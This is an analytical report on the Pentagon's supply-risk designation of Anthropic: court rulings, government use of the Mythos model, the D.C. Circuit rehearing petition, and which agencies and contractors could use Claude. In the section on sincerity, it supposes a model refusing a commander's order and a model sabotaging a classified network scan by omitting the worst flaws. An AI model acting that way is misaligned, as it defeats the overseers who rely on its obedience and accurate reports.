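While the government was defending its finding against Anthropic, parts of it were trying to get Mythos, the company's newest model. The argument against the Pentagon is that officials who really feared sabotage would not want it in sensitive work, so the finding was not sincere.

Lin accepted this. In her account, Anthropic had briefed senior officials before releasing Mythos Preview, given government partners access to it, and stayed in frequent contact with agencies about using it. White House officials had discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with Amodei. She also cited press reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model, although the federal chief information officer had said in late April that no agency had done so. She wrote that the government's conduct was inconsistent with "any genuine belief that Anthropic is an adversary".

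Her ruling did not depend on the point, because Lin had already decided for Anthropic under the ordinary free-speech test. She used it as one of three contradictions when she then applied a looser test for government contractors. The other two were Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and Michael's email saying that a deal was "very close". When she separately discussed pretext under administrative law, she relied on the email again but did not mention Mythos. Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the information it had at the time, and Anthropic did not announce Mythos Preview until five weeks after Hegseth signed.

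The government gave Lin no evidence to explain the collaboration. According to Lawfare, its general defense was that it distrusted Anthropic and worried about undisclosed guardrails in the company's products. Outside court, Michael had said that agencies were only evaluating Mythos. That is a good explanation for the NSA's tests, since it makes sense to test a product you distrust, but it does not work as well for CISA, which was to scan other agencies' networks with Mythos Preview and would have had to rely on its findings.

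The government could also have argued that different people were involved. Bessent's interest in Mythos is weak evidence of what Hegseth believed in March. But the NSA answers to Hegseth, and its use of the model had been in the news for more than six weeks when he refused to reconsider on June 3.

One could also reply that searching for software flaws is less dangerous than fighting a war. If Mythos misses a flaw, an engineer may find it next week, whereas a commander whose software refuses an order may have no time to replace it. That distinction is fair if the worry is refusal, but it is much weaker for sabotage, because a hostile company's model could search a classified network and leave the worst flaws out of its results.

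This is also why the argument is weaker in the D.C. Circuit. Katsas did not mention Mythos when he summarized his reasons, and neither CCIA nor Bot Mutiny reports that he discussed it elsewhere. Under his reading of Section 4713, the Pentagon only had to believe that Anthropic might make Claude decline a task. An official could sincerely believe that and still want to use Mythos to find bugs.

The government's interest in Mythos is good evidence that few officials outside the Pentagon saw Anthropic as an enemy, but only modest evidence of what Hegseth thought. Michael's email is much better evidence of insincerity, because Michael had written the case against Anthropic.

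White House guidance on Mythos therefore became less risky for the Pentagon's lawyers after September 25. In the spring it could have strengthened Anthropic's case in both courts. By the autumn it would have made little difference in the D.C. Circuit, unless that court adopted Henderson's view of the statute.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). The full court takes few cases, but Anthropic argued that this one qualified because it raised "questions of exceptional importance" and because the three judges' ruling conflicted with earlier decisions.

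In its rehearing petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objected that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also repeated its claim that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned that American companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

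The judges had not acted on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear this one and still side with the Pentagon. Agreeing to rehear it would not by itself lift the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November.

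In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been waiting for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Lin's final ruling in August has probably made that appeal pointless, so the government would need to challenge that ruling instead. WIRED expected years of appeals over both decisions, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Who could use Claude at the end of 2026

A civilian agency, such as the Treasury, could buy Claude. The Pentagon's designation did not apply to civilian agencies, and Lin had ruled that carrying out Trump's order to stop using Claude was unlawful. The agency could also choose another supplier for ordinary reasons, such as price.

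The White House could still make the agency's position more secure. Trump could withdraw his order so no appeal could revive it, and OMB could give agencies the instructions on Mythos they lacked in June.

The September ruling created a new risk for Anthropic. Any agency head can use Section 4713, and under the majority's reading, one who disliked Anthropic's terms could exclude the company without showing malice. The White House could prevent this by telling agencies to consult OMB before designating an American company.

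The designation covers the NSA as part of the Pentagon, so guidance for civilian agencies would not help it. Neither court decided whether the NSA could lawfully use Mythos, and Lin cited its reported use only as evidence about the government's motives. The most secure basis for using Mythos was still an exemption from the Pentagon's removal order. The White House could press for one, or Trump could order the Pentagon to allow the NSA's work.

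An ordinary Pentagon office gained almost nothing from Anthropic's victory in August. The broader Section 4713 designation still applied to it, and the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude came four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. Only Hegseth, or Trump acting through him, could let the office use Claude again, and the office and Anthropic would then have to agree on a contract. Even if Anthropic won the rehearing, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

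**A defense contractor** had to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work but could use it for civilian and commercial customers. Lin had rejected Hegseth's broader ban, but she noted that the Pentagon could still enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that deal with Anthropic, which would be very hard for a contractor to prove. The White House could reduce this risk by having Hegseth withdraw his February post and promise in writing not to hold unrelated work against contractors.

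Contractors that restrict how their products can be used face an additional risk. OpenAI's Pentagon contract, for example, prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans. If the Pentagon objected to that clause and OpenAI refused to drop it, Hegseth could cite the September ruling to justify using Section 4713 against the company. Trump could prevent this by ordering agencies to use Section 4713 only against deceptive suppliers, as Henderson thought Congress had intended. But in his June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.
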